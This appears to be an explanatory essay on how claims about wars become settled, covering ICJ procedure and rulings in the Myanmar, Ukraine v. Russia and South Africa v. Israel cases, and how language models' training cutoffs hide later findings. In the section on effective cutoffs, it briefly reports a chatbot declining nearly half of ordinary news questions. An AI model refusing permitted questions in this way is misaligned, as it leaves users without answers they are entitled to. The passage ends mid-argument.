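# How claims about ongoing wars become settled or unsettled, and how AI models with a training cutoff should report them

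## What it means for a wartime claim to be settled, and what a training cutoff hides

Claims about an ongoing war change over time. The first report of an airstrike may blame the wrong side, an investigation may correct the report months later, and a court may take years to decide whether the strike broke the law. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about such events. These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn from text collected up to a certain date, called the training cutoff. A model's account of a war can therefore be accurate as of the cutoff but wrong by the time someone reads it.

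"Settled" means different things to different people. A newspaper may treat a claim as settled once a few witnesses agree, while a judge will want much more evidence. It is more useful to ask about a claim's status, which is how firmly someone has established it, on what date, and to what standard of proof. Every answer about a war also has an as-of date, the date for which it gives the status, even when the answer leaves that date out.

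### Three ways a claim changes

In an invented war, a missile hits the railway station in the rebel-held town of Velmora on 3 March 2025. The government announces that a rebel rocket misfired, and most newspapers carry that account. In August the government's army captures the town. In October weapons specialists publish a study of the fragments and conclude that the missile came from a government launcher. In 2029 an international court rules that the strike violated a treaty.

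The correct answer to "Who holds Velmora?" was the rebels in June and the government in September. Both answers were right on their dates, because control of Velmora changed in between.

Who hit the station is a different sort of question, because the true answer stayed the same while the evidence changed. Anyone who blamed the rebels in June was wrong then, even if the mistake was reasonable.

The court's ruling changes the status of the claim that the strike was unlawful, even though the front line has not moved and no new physical evidence has been found. Lawyers could argue either way before 2029, but the court had the authority to decide the question, and the government must accept its answer.

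Each of these changes requires a different correction to an old answer. "The rebels hold Velmora" needs a date, and "The rebels hit the station" needs to be withdrawn. "Lawyers dispute whether the strike was legal" needs the name of the court and an exact account of what it decided, which is where most problems arise.

### Fact, law and procedure

Who fired is a question of fact, whether the firing was unlawful is a question of law, and whether a particular court has jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case, is a question of procedure. This distinction appears in the Statute, or governing treaty, of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. If one side fails to appear, Article 53 requires the judges to satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the other side's claim is well founded "in fact and law".

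A court can settle one of these and leave the others open. Ukraine went to the ICJ in February 2022, after President Putin cited an alleged genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk to justify Russia's invasion. Outlook India recounts that in February 2024 the Court decided it could hear Ukraine's request for a declaration that there was no credible evidence of Ukraine committing genocide, but could not hear Ukraine's claims that Russia's use of force violated the 1948 Genocide Convention. This ruling was procedural. The judges did not decide whether the use of force was lawful, though a reader could easily take the ruling to mean that it was.

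A court can also settle a legal question while the death toll remains an estimate. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice held that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, in 2017. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the judges considered an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths supported by the evidence but did not conclusively determine the total.

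### The stages of a case at the International Court of Justice

Most misreporting of the Court comes from confusing one stage of a case with another, so it is worth going through them in order.

A state usually opens a case by filing an application that names the other party and the subject of the dispute, although two states can also bring a dispute together by special agreement. An application is a set of allegations, and filing it establishes only that a case exists.

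If the applicant thinks that the rights at stake are in immediate danger, it can ask for provisional measures. These are interim orders that protect the rights while the case is pending. The respondent may ask for them too, though it seldom does. A handbook that the Registry of the International Court of Justice (2019) prepared describes such requests as taking priority over all other business and generally producing a decision within three to four weeks. In the *LaGrand* case the Court needed 24 hours. The judges order measures only if five conditions hold:

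- The Court has jurisdiction prima facie, meaning that on a first look the treaty or declaration that the applicant relies on seems to cover the dispute.
- The rights that the applicant claims are at least plausible.
- A link exists between those rights and the measures that the applicant wants.
- There is a risk of irreparable prejudice, that is, of harm that a later judgment could not undo.
- The matter is urgent, because the harm could come before the final decision.

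None of the five requires the judges to decide whether the respondent broke the law. Plausibility tests whether the claimed rights could exist and need protection, and a state can pass that test without proving that anybody violated them. The orders are still binding, as the Court stated in its 2001 *LaGrand* judgment. An accurate description therefore has to say both that the order is binding and that it does not decide the case. The Court may also modify its measures later, so even an interim order has to be described as of a particular date.

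Next the respondent may raise preliminary objections, arguing that the Court lacks jurisdiction or that the application is inadmissible. It has three months to do so after receiving the Memorial, the applicant's first full written argument. Work on the substance of the case then stops while the judges consider the objections. The International Court of Justice handbook lists three possible outcomes. If the judges uphold an objection, the case ends, though the applicant may be able to revive it if the obstacle later disappears. If they reject all the objections, the case resumes. If they decide that an objection is too closely tied to the substance to answer separately, the case also resumes, and they consider both together.

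This stage can undo what people inferred from an earlier one. Judges who found jurisdiction "prima facie" when they ordered provisional measures may conclude, after a full examination, that the court has none. From 1946 to the end of 2018, states formally raised preliminary objections in 47 cases and succeeded in about two-thirds of them. Objections that failed still delayed the final decision by more than a year.

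At the merits stage, the Court makes its final decision on whether the respondent broke the law. The respondent answers the Memorial with a Counter-Memorial, and the Court often allows a further round, a Reply and a Rejoinder. Hearings follow, generally lasting two or three weeks, and then the judges deliberate in secret and decide by majority. Last, the Court decides what the responsible state must restore and pay as reparations. It may deal with some of this in the merits judgment and leave the rest for later.

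*The Gambia v. Myanmar* went through all of it, and took seven years and eight days from application to merits judgment.

| Date | Stage | What the Court had decided | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2019 | Application | Nothing | Everything |
| 23 January 2020 | Provisional measures | Myanmar must protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence | Full jurisdiction; whether genocide took place |
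| 22 July 2022 | Preliminary objections | The Court has jurisdiction and the application is admissible | Whether genocide took place |
| 19 November 2026 | Merits | Myanmar committed genocide | The amount of any compensation |

In 2021, the correct answer to whether the ICJ had found genocide in Myanmar was "no, but it has issued binding orders". In December 2026, the same answer would be outdated and wrong.

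Court calendars give some indication of when a judgment will come. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that written pleadings in the case South Africa brought against Israel over Gaza in December 2023 run until 22 May 2029. A merits judgment before then is unlikely, and a model could know that years ahead. The court could still order new provisional measures within a month.

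### How far a judgment reaches

Under Article 59 of the Statute, a decision of the Court binds only the parties, and only in that case. The Peace Palace Library's *International Court of Justice* explains that the Court has no formal doctrine of precedent, although the judges may consult earlier decisions when they interpret the law. The ruling on Myanmar therefore settles nothing about Israel or Russia, though its reasoning may well persuade the same judges in those cases.

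Article 63 lets other states that have signed a treaty intervene when the Court has to interpret it, and the Court's interpretation then binds them as well. Eleven states intervened in the Myanmar case. They are bound by the judgment's interpretation of the Genocide Convention but not by its finding against Myanmar.

Judgments are final and without appeal under Article 60, but Article 61 lets a party apply for revision if it discovers a decisive fact that neither it nor the Court knew at the time, provided the party's ignorance was not due to negligence. The party must apply within six months of the discovery and within ten years of the judgment. So even a claim at the firm end of the scale can be reopened under these conditions.

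A ruling against a state also does not settle which individuals are guilty. The ICJ cannot prosecute individuals, as the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) points out in *ICJ*, so convicting a general requires a separate trial in a criminal court.

### The standard of proof for genocidal intent

The legal meaning of genocide is much narrower than the everyday one. Under the Genocide Convention, killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group is genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy that group, wholly or in part. The other acts the Convention lists, such as causing serious bodily harm or preventing births, require the same intent. Mass killing without that intent may be a different grave crime.

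Intent is hard to prove because governments rarely write it down. Martin's primer *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026) separates three questions that public debate conflates. The first is the standard of proof, and the Court requires evidence that is "fully conclusive". The second is what judges may infer from conduct when they have no convincing proof of a general plan. They may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn". The third is what intent means. A commander may burn villages in order to destroy a people, or for some other reason while knowing that the people will not survive, and lawyers disagree about whether that knowledge counts as intent.

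Whether a claim of genocide succeeds depends mostly on the rule of inference. If an army's conduct fits an intent to drive a group out as well as it fits an intent to destroy it, the claim fails, because destruction is not the only reasonable inference. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that intent to destroy must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. An army can therefore be found to have committed genocide even if it also had a military aim, such as defeating insurgents among the population it wanted to destroy.

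The law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) summarises two older cases that show how the standard works in practice. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not attribute the killings to Serbia, and held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to cooperate in punishing it. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, the Court found that both sides had committed serious crimes, including killings, but dismissed both genocide claims because neither side had proved specific intent.

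It is thus correct to report that the Court rejected the genocide claim in the Croatian case, but badly wrong to report that it found no atrocities took place. Many atrocities may have taken place even if genocide was not proved to this standard. Critics think the standard is too high. Before the Myanmar judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described the Court's approach to evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". Whether or not that criticism is fair, it is a reason to name the standard when reporting the result. An investigator using a lower standard may conclude that genocide occurred without contradicting the Court's conclusion that nobody has proved it.

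### What a model has learned, and up to when

A language model first learns by predicting text, mostly from the web, in a phase called pretraining. Developers then train it further on instructions and on people's preferences among its answers. The training cutoff is the date after which these data include no material, or almost none. Developers can add newer text later, but training on it can make the model lose things it knew before. They therefore make major updates rarely (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*). Between updates, the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone, does not change.

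A system prompt is one way to give a model facts from after its cutoff. It is a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the model reads before the user's message. It often includes today's date and can include news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a stated cutoff of November 2024, yet its system prompt included a sentence about Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. A sentence like that updates one fact, but not the thousands of others that have changed since the cutoff.

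A search tool lets the model query a search engine and read the results before answering. But something has to trigger the search, and many questions don't appear to depend on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 one such question, about lead in factory workers' blood, without giving it a search tool. The model relied on outdated American thresholds, did not mention a stricter European limit from February 2024, and gave no sign of doubt. They warn that a model with search may also fail to recognise that such a question depends on the date.

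The date on a web page is also poor evidence of when its contents became known. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese survivors' group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. Either someone had updated the page or the search engine had misdated it.

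A developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. Researchers use the term effective cutoff for the date up to which a model knows a given subject well. Pęzik and colleagues estimated cutoffs by asking a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2, and looking for the dates at which the average score dropped sharply. For xAI's Grok 4, the drop came in late 2024, close to the stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it came in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to the developer. The average for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and then to 0.05 after December 2024. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't reflect the nearly two years of patchier knowledge before it.

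Some of that patchiness may come from refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly half the questions in its middle period, and a model may decline a question even if its training data included the answer. The questions also all came from British and American outlets, so the results are probably a poor guide to a war covered best in other languages.

A model's knowledge can thin out before its stated cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who traced this mismatch to web archives. A recent snapshot of the web contains a lot of old text, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates miss much of it. People are also still writing about the last months before a cutoff when the training data is collected.

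A model's training data can also include news from after its stated cutoff. Some developers' stated cutoffs refer only to pretraining, and data from later phases may include some more recent news. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and when Paleka and colleagues asked, it did not identify any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. After they changed the system prompt to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the presidents' meeting of 15 November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a visit in October.

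### Event date and finding date

Database designers handle a version of this problem by keeping two dates for every fact. Valid time is when the fact holds in the world, and transaction time is when the database recorded it. If a clerk records in May that an employee moved in February, the new address has a valid time starting in February and a transaction time in May.

The counterparts for wartime claims are the event date, when something happened, and the finding date, when a body with the evidence or the authority said what had happened. The fit is loose, because a database stamps its entries automatically, whereas someone has to judge which body's finding counts, but the distinction still applies. For example, in 2002 Enron, the American energy company, drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Paleka and colleagues note that many data repositories no longer show the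 original figures. A model whose training stopped in 2001 would have the opposite problem, because it would have the old figures and no sign of the new ones.

Here *e* is the event date, *f* is the finding date and *c* is the model's effective cutoff. A finding never comes before its event, so the dates can fall in only three orders.

If *e* and *f* both fall before *c*, the model has had a chance to learn about both the event and the finding. But hundreds of articles about the station at Velmora blamed the rebels in March, and perhaps a dozen corrected that account in October, so a model trained on all of them could still have learned the first version better.

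If both fall after *c*, neither is in the model's training data. The model may deny that the event happened, as ChatGPT did with the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Such errors are embarrassing and fairly easy to catch, because anyone who has seen the news will notice them.

The dangerous case is an event that happened before the cutoff and a finding about it that came after. For example, a model with a cutoff of June 2025 might be asked in 2026 who hit Velmora station in March 2025. Its training data includes the date, the number of platforms, the names of the dead and the government's statement, and nearly all of the coverage blamed the rebels. A rule such as "be careful about events after June 2025" does not apply, because the strike happened before then, and nothing in the question's wording suggests that a search is needed. The model therefore wrongly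 blames the rebels, as fluently as it would give a correct answer.

A training cutoff hides both the events that came after it and every later finding about earlier events, including events the model knows well. Tests like the one Pęzik and colleagues built cannot detect this second gap, because their questions are about news at the time it broke. If a war began before a model's cutoff, investigators who reach the site late and courts that have not yet held a hearing will for years go on producing findings about its first months.

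## Court orders in Ukraine v. Russia, 2022 to 2026

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, well before the training cutoff of any current chatbot. The scope of the court case that Ukraine brought two days later has changed twice, so a model trained on plenty of data about the invasion can still describe the case wrongly.

The case is called *Allegations of Genocide*, and its narrow subject comes from the limits on the Court's jurisdiction. Ukraine relied on a single treaty clause, Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which lets the ICJ hear disputes about that treaty. Ukraine asked the Court to declare that, contrary to President Putin's claim, nobody had committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two eastern regions that make up the Donbas. It also asked for a declaration that Russia's false allegation gave it no basis under the Convention for invading, or for recognising two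 breakaway "republics" there. (Ukraine has another case against Russia at the same court, on terrorism financing and racial discrimination, and people often confuse the two.)

### The order of 16 March 2022

Ukraine asked for provisional measures on the day it filed its case. Russia did not attend the hearing on 7 March but sent a document asking the Court to drop the case. Russia argued that its operation was based on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, that the Genocide Convention does not regulate the use of force, and that Putin's mention of genocide was not a legal justification under the Convention.

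The Court declined. Its order, the International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide* (2022), contains three measures:

- Russia must immediately suspend the military operations it began on 24 February (13 votes to 2).
- Russia must ensure that armed units it directs or supports, and people under its control, do nothing to further those operations (13 votes to 2).
- Both states must refrain from anything that might aggravate the dispute (unanimous).

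Vice-President Gevorgian and Judge Xue voted against the first two. Ukraine had also asked that Russia report regularly on its compliance, but the judges refused.

The judges wrote that the Court was "not in possession of evidence substantiating" Russia's allegation of genocide on Ukrainian territory. This statement is easy to overstate because it describes only the evidence they had three weeks into the war, when Russia had contested only their jurisdiction. They did not find that no genocide had taken place, and they wrote in the same order that they could not yet make definitive findings of fact. They also called it "doubtful" that the Convention allows one state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish an alleged genocide. On that basis, they held that Ukraine had a plausible right not to face Russian military operations launched for that purpose.

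The judges had a firmer basis for their findings about the danger. They cited numerous civilian deaths, people without drinking water or heating, and large numbers trying to flee the worst-hit cities. They wrote that an operation on that scale inevitably causes loss of life. An interim order can show that serious harm is likely before the final judgment and that the judgment could not undo it, but not who is right about the dispute. The judges added that their decision "in no way prejudges" the merits, or even whether the Court could hear the case.

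The Citizen (2024), a South African newspaper, wrote that the Court had "sided with Ukraine" in March 2022. Ukraine did win its request for an order, but it had not won its arguments about genocide or the invasion, and it was about to lose the chance to have the invasion argument heard.

### The judgment of 2 February 2024

Ukraine reworded its claims in its Memorial of July 2022. Russia raised six preliminary objections that October. The Court allowed 32 other states to intervene on how to interpret the Convention.

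The International Court of Justice's *Allegations of Genocide* (2024) divides the dispute into Ukraine's request to be cleared of genocide and its accusation that Russia violated the Genocide Convention. The Court allowed only the request to proceed.

| What Ukraine asked the Court to declare | Result in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| There is no credible evidence that Ukraine is responsible for genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk | Goes on to the merits |
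| Russia's use of force violates Articles I and IV of the Convention | No jurisdiction |
| Russia's recognition of the two "republics" violates the same articles | No jurisdiction |
| Russia violated the order of March 2022 by failing to suspend its operations | No ruling |

In its application, Ukraine asked the Court to declare that no acts of genocide had taken place. The surviving claim, as worded in Ukraine's Memorial, asks the Court to declare that there is "no credible evidence" that Ukraine was responsible for genocide. Russia objected that this was a new claim, but the judges treated it as a clarification of the old one. So even if Ukraine wins, "the Court ruled that no genocide took place in the Donbas" may overstate the result.

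Russia also argued that a state cannot ask the Court to declare it innocent. The judges found no answer in earlier cases. They allowed the claim by 13 votes to 3 because the two states were at war and Russia said it had taken its measures to prevent and punish the alleged genocide.

The court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that it had no jurisdiction over the claim about the use of force. To decide this, the judges assumed that everything Ukraine alleged was true and asked whether it could violate Articles I and IV of the Genocide Convention. Article I obliges states to prevent and punish genocide, and Article IV requires them to punish the perpetrators, including heads of government. Ukraine's complaint was that Russia had invented a genocide, not that it had neglected either duty, and the judges found it difficult to see how inventing a genocide could violate a duty to prevent one.

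The first of Ukraine's two answers was that states must carry out treaties in good faith and that Russia had abused this one. The judges accepted this duty of good faith but held that it creates no obligation where none would otherwise exist. If a state invokes a treaty falsely, its legal argument fails, but it has not necessarily broken the treaty.

In its other answer, Ukraine cited the Court's statement in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, quoted in the 2022 order, that a state trying to prevent genocide must stay within the limits of international law. Ukraine inferred that a state that exceeds those limits violates the Convention. The judges replied that the limits come from other rules, including those on the use of force, which the Convention does not incorporate. If the invasion was unlawful, Russia violated those other rules, over which the Court had no jurisdiction in this case.

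President Donoghue and Judges Sebutinde, Robinson and Charlesworth voted the other way. The majority included Yves Daudet, whom Ukraine had chosen under a rule that lets a state name a judge if none on the bench has its nationality. Sympathy for Russia therefore doesn't explain the result well.

In March 2022 the Court protected a right that it called plausible, but in February 2024 it decided that it could not hear the claim based on that right. Anyone who had expected the final judgment to follow the 2022 order was wrong. The 2024 decision did not clear Russia, because the judges wrote that states remain responsible for unlawful acts whether or not a court has jurisdiction.

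### What remains of the 2022 measures

Russia kept fighting after the 2022 order to suspend military operations, and it is unclear whether that order still binds Russia. None of the nine points in the 2024 judgment's operative clause, which lists what the judges decided, lifts or confirms the order's measures.

In *International Court of Justice rules that Russia must answer*, written for a Ukrainian human rights group three days after the judgment, Coynash (2024) stated that the order remained in force and that Russia might have to pay reparations. The text of the order gives some support to the first claim, because the judges required Russia to suspend its operations "pending the final decision in the case", and the case is still pending.

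Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End?* (October 2024) treats the same point as an open question, because such measures protect rights at stake in the case. The first two measures protected Ukraine's right not to be attacked on the pretext of genocide. In February 2024, the Court said that it could not rule on the claim that Russia's use of force violated the Convention. If the measures depend on that claim, they lapsed then. It is easier to argue that the third measure, against aggravating the dispute, still applies, since part of the dispute remains.

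Whether Russia violated the order while it was undoubtedly in force is also a separate question. Ukraine asked for a ruling on that, and a lapse in 2024 would not by itself excuse what Russia did in the two years before. A careful answer today would say that the Court ordered Russia in March 2022 to suspend its operations, and that lawyers have questioned whether the order survived the 2024 judgment. The statement "Russia is under a binding order to stop the war" was accurate in 2023 but now needs that qualification.

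### The order of 5 December 2025

Russia filed its Counter-Memorial on 18 November 2024, after two extensions, and included counter-claims, which are claims a respondent makes against the applicant in the same case. Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues count eight in *ICJ’s Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*. Russia alleges, among other things, that Ukraine committed and incited genocide, failed to prevent it, and failed to investigate and punish those responsible. Ukraine argued that the Court should not admit the counter-claims.

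By 11 votes to 4, the International Court of Justice found Russia's counter-claims "admissible as such". Article 80 of the Rules of Court requires a counter-claim to fall within the Court's jurisdiction and be "directly connected" with the subject of the original claim. According to the press release on the order, *Allegations of Genocide* (2025), the majority found that Article IX covers the counter-claims because they allege violations of the Convention. It found them directly connected with Ukraine's claim because they concern the same set of facts, both states rely on the same treaty, and Russia intends to use mostly the same evidence to refute Ukraine's claim and prove its counter-claims.

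Judges Abraham, Gómez Robledo and Cleveland dissented, as did Daudet. Donets and colleagues report that several of the dissenters doubted that the counter-claims were directly connected to Ukraine's claim. Since 2024 Ukraine had been asking only for a declaration about its own conduct, while Russia wanted the Court to hold Ukraine responsible for violations. Abraham thought the counter-claims resembled a defence on the merits, and Daudet wrote that the two states' legal purposes had nothing in common. Gómez Robledo and Daudet also objected that the counter-claims would enlarge and prolong the case. Under Article 80 the Court "may" entertain a counter-claim, so the judges could have refused even if both conditions were met.

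The majority's position on the facts is hard to dispute, because whether Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas is the same question whichever state asks it. The dissenters have a stronger argument about fairness. Donets and colleagues, whose organisation works on litigation over Russia's invasion, object that Russia can now seek a ruling on Ukraine's responsibility while Ukraine cannot seek one on Russia's. They are right about the imbalance, although it began with the 2024 judgment.

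Russia also now has a heavier burden of proof. Foysal explains in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia's Counter-claims Admissibility Order* that Ukraine previously had to prove a negative without knowing what evidence Russia thought it had. Russia must now prove its own allegations to the "fully conclusive" standard. But "credible evidence" is a lower standard, so the Court could find some credible evidence of genocide and still hold that Russia had not proved it, in which case both states would lose. A headline such as "Court rejects Russia's genocide claim" would then be accurate, but readers would wrongly assume that Ukraine had obtained its declaration.

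Foysal expects Russia to fail, and thinks this would imply, on Russia's own terms, that the invasion was unlawful. He accepts that the Court would not itself have found this. The inference is also weaker than he suggests, because Russia told the judges in 2022 that its legal basis for invading was self-defence, not the Genocide Convention. A ruling against Russia on genocide would damage the public case for the invasion but would not decide the self-defence argument.

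The Court gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to file its Reply and Russia until 7 December 2027 to file its Rejoinder. (Foysal swaps the two labels, an error a model could easily repeat.) The Court can extend such deadlines. It moved the deadline for Russia's Counter-Memorial from 2 August 2024 to 16 September and then to 18 November. If a model's training data includes only the December 2025 timetable, the model has no basis for reporting that Ukraine filed on time or received an extension, and should check the Court's case page first. The Court is very unlikely to rule on the merits before Russia files its Rejoinder.

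### How each side read the 2025 order

According to the state news agency TASS, Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that the Court had sided with Russia and found Moscow's demands fully admissible despite Kyiv's objections. The claim about admissibility is roughly right. TASS added that the decision meant, "de-facto", that the Court "recognizes the validity of Moscow's arguments", which is wrong unless it refers only to the arguments about admissibility. The judges agreed to hear Russia's allegations but did not decide whether they are true. Donets and colleagues point out that even questions of jurisdiction and admissibility can come up again at the merits stage.

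The votes are also evidence against the idea that the court was taking sides. Sebutinde and Charlesworth, who had voted in 2024 to hear Ukraine's claims about the invasion, voted in 2025 to admit Russia's counter-claims. Abraham voted against hearing even Ukraine's surviving claim, and later against admitting the counter-claims.

On the Ukrainian side, ZN.UA's *Russia’s Counterclaim at the International Court of Justice* accurately described the order as procedural. Its headline also denied that the order was a victory for Moscow, which depends on what counts as a victory, since Russia got what it had asked for over Ukraine's opposition. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, went further and helped produce a legal memorandum that criticised the order and accused Russia of weaponising its counter-claims. The memorandum's argument concerns Russia's motives and the quality of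 the Court's reasoning, and whether it is right does not affect what the judges decided.

*Genocide case*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, reported the decision and its deadlines faithfully, but its headline was that the Court "accepts" Russia's counter-claim. A lawyer would take this to mean that the Court will consider the counter-claim, but many other readers would think that the Court believed it.

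### One-sentence summaries and how they aged

The April 2022 summary below is now partly false. The March 2024 summary is still true but leaves out half the case. The omission is harder to catch than a false statement, because a fact-checker who checked every clause would find nothing wrong. A model whose knowledge of the case ends in 2024 would probably give the March 2024 summary.

| As-of date | Accurate summary on that date | What is now wrong or misleading |
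|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | The ICJ has ordered Russia to suspend its military operations while it considers whether Russia's genocide allegation is false and whether the invasion has any basis in the Genocide Convention. | The Court is no longer considering the invasion, because it found in 2024 that it had no jurisdiction over that claim. It is also disputed whether the order to suspend operations is still in force. |
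| March 2024 | The ICJ will decide whether there is credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk, but it cannot decide whether Russia's invasion violated the Genocide Convention. | Nothing in it is false, but it omits Russia's counter-claims. A reader would not learn that the Court could now hold Ukraine responsible for genocide. |
| Late 2026 | The ICJ has yet to decide either Ukraine's request to be cleared of genocide in Donetsk and Luhansk or Russia's counter-claims that Ukraine violated the Genocide Convention, and it cannot rule in this case on whether Russia's invasion was lawful. | Nothing yet. Check for new filings, extensions and orders before using it. |

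## Court orders in South Africa v. Israel, and the dispute over the word "plausible"

South Africa sued Israel at the ICJ on 29 December 2023, twelve weeks after Hamas and other armed groups killed more than 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. It accused Israel of committing genocide against Palestinians in Gaza in the war that followed, and of failing to prevent and punish genocide and incitement to it. Israel called the accusation unfounded in fact and law, and "morally repugnant". Like Ukraine, South Africa relied on Article IX of the Genocide Convention for jurisdiction, so the Court cannot decide in this case whether Israel committed war crimes.

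The judges issued three binding orders in the first half of 2024 and have not yet considered the merits. Much of the confusion about the case comes from the word "plausible" in the first order.

### The three orders of 2024

South Africa asked the ICJ for nine measures, beginning with an immediate suspension of Israel's military operations in and against Gaza. The court ordered six measures, which did not include a suspension (*Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, 2024). It added to these measures in March and again in May.

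| Order | What had changed | What the Court newly required of Israel | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | First order in the case | Prevent genocidal acts; ensure that its military commits none; prevent and punish incitement to genocide; enable aid and basic services; preserve evidence; report within a month | 16–1 on incitement and aid, 15–2 on the rest |
| 28 March | Hunger had worsened, and the judges wrote that "famine is setting in" | Ensure unhindered aid at scale, with more land crossings; ensure that its military does not violate Palestinians' rights under the Convention, including by blocking aid; report within a month | Unanimous on aid, 15–1 on the rest |
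| 24 May | Israel had begun a ground offensive in Rafah, and about 800,000 people had left the area | Halt the Rafah offensive, in disputed wording; keep the Rafah crossing open; give UN-mandated investigators access to Gaza; report within a month | 13–2 on every point |

The vote totals fell because fewer judges sat, not because support declined. There were seventeen judges in January, sixteen in March and fifteen in May. The only judges who voted against any measure were Julia Sebutinde and Aharon Barak, the judge Israel had chosen for the case. Even Barak voted for the January measures on incitement and aid, and he and Sebutinde both voted for the March measure on aid, according to the ICJ's *The Court indicates additional provisional measures* (2024).

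On 12 February, South Africa asked the Court to act on the situation in Rafah. Four days later, the Court declined, saying that the January measures already applied there and that no new ones were needed. The statement "The Court has refused to order anything further on Rafah" was correct in February but wrong by the end of May.

Israel told the Court in March 2024 that South Africa's new accusations were "outrageous and categorically denied", in observations reprinted in Politicsweb's *Gaza at ICJ*. Four judges regretted that the Court's March order did not explicitly require Israel to suspend its military operations (*Joint declaration of Judges Xue, Brant, Gómez Robledo and Tladi*, 2024).

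The ICJ's third order, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2024), summarises the two governments' incompatible accounts of Rafah in May. South Africa described the city as the last refuge for 1.5 million Palestinians and argued that the way Israel was fighting was itself genocidal. Israel replied that Rafah was a Hamas stronghold, that its operations there were limited and localised, and that it had marked out a humanitarian area and opened a new land crossing. It argued that a halt would leave 132 hostages in Hamas's tunnels. The judges were "not convinced" that Israel's evacuation efforts were enough to protect the people it had displaced. They also wrote that the order did not prejudge any finding on whether Israel had complied with the earlier two orders, so it does not show that the Court found Israel in breach of them.

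### What the judges called plausible

In January the judges concluded that "at least some of the rights claimed by South Africa" met the plausibility test for provisional measures. They named the right of Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide and related acts, and South Africa's right to seek Israel's compliance with the Convention.

Many people took this to mean that the Court had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. Leiden University (2024) published an interview that month in which one of its academics said there was now "a plausible case of genocide for Israel to answer". In April, Galand and Muller's *The ICJ's Findings on Plausible Genocide in Gaza* (2024) went further and described the order as a finding of "plausible violations" of the Convention. It noted that the judges had relied on statements by UN officials and three Israeli leaders: President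 Herzog, Defence Minister Gallant and Israel Katz, then energy minister. According to the BBC's *What did ICJ ruling mean in South Africa's genocide case against Israel?*, the same reading appeared in UN press releases and many news reports, including the BBC's own.

In Britain, some 600 lawyers, including four former Supreme Court justices, wrote to the prime minister in April 2024 asking him to stop arms sales to Israel. Their letter referred to a "plausible risk of genocide". UK Lawyers for Israel argued in a reply that the Court had found only that Palestinians in Gaza had a plausible right to protection. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court justice, told a parliamentary committee that he found it "barely arguable" that the judges had merely accepted this right as a matter of abstract law. Natasha Hausdorff of UK Lawyers for Israel replied that his reading disregarded the Court's "unambiguous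 statements".

Joan Donoghue, who had been the Court's president when it made the order, tried to settle the matter on the BBC's *HARDtalk* the next day. She said the shorthand that there was a plausible case of genocide "isn't what the court decided". By her account, the Court had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to be protected from genocide and that South Africa could bring the claim. The BBC's *Former head of ICJ explains ruling on genocide case against Israel* reports that she also stressed the Court's finding of a risk of irreparable harm to that right.

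Her correction matches the text. The judges wrote that they were not required to establish whether Israel had violated the Convention, and that they could decide that only at the merits stage. But her answer continued past the clip that most people remember, and the SA Jewish Report quotes her as adding that the Court "then looked at the facts as well". It is harder to determine what the judges were looking for in those facts.

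### Whether the test also covers conduct

The order is good evidence that the plausibility test has some factual content. Palestinians in Gaza, like every group the Genocide Convention protects, have a right not to be subjected to genocide whether or not there is a war. If the judges had been checking only whether that right exists, they could have finished in a sentence. They spent eight paragraphs on deaths, displacement, hunger and the statements of Israeli leaders, and then concluded that these "facts and circumstances" made the rights plausible. Those paragraphs were not only about the danger, which the judges considered separately later in the order.

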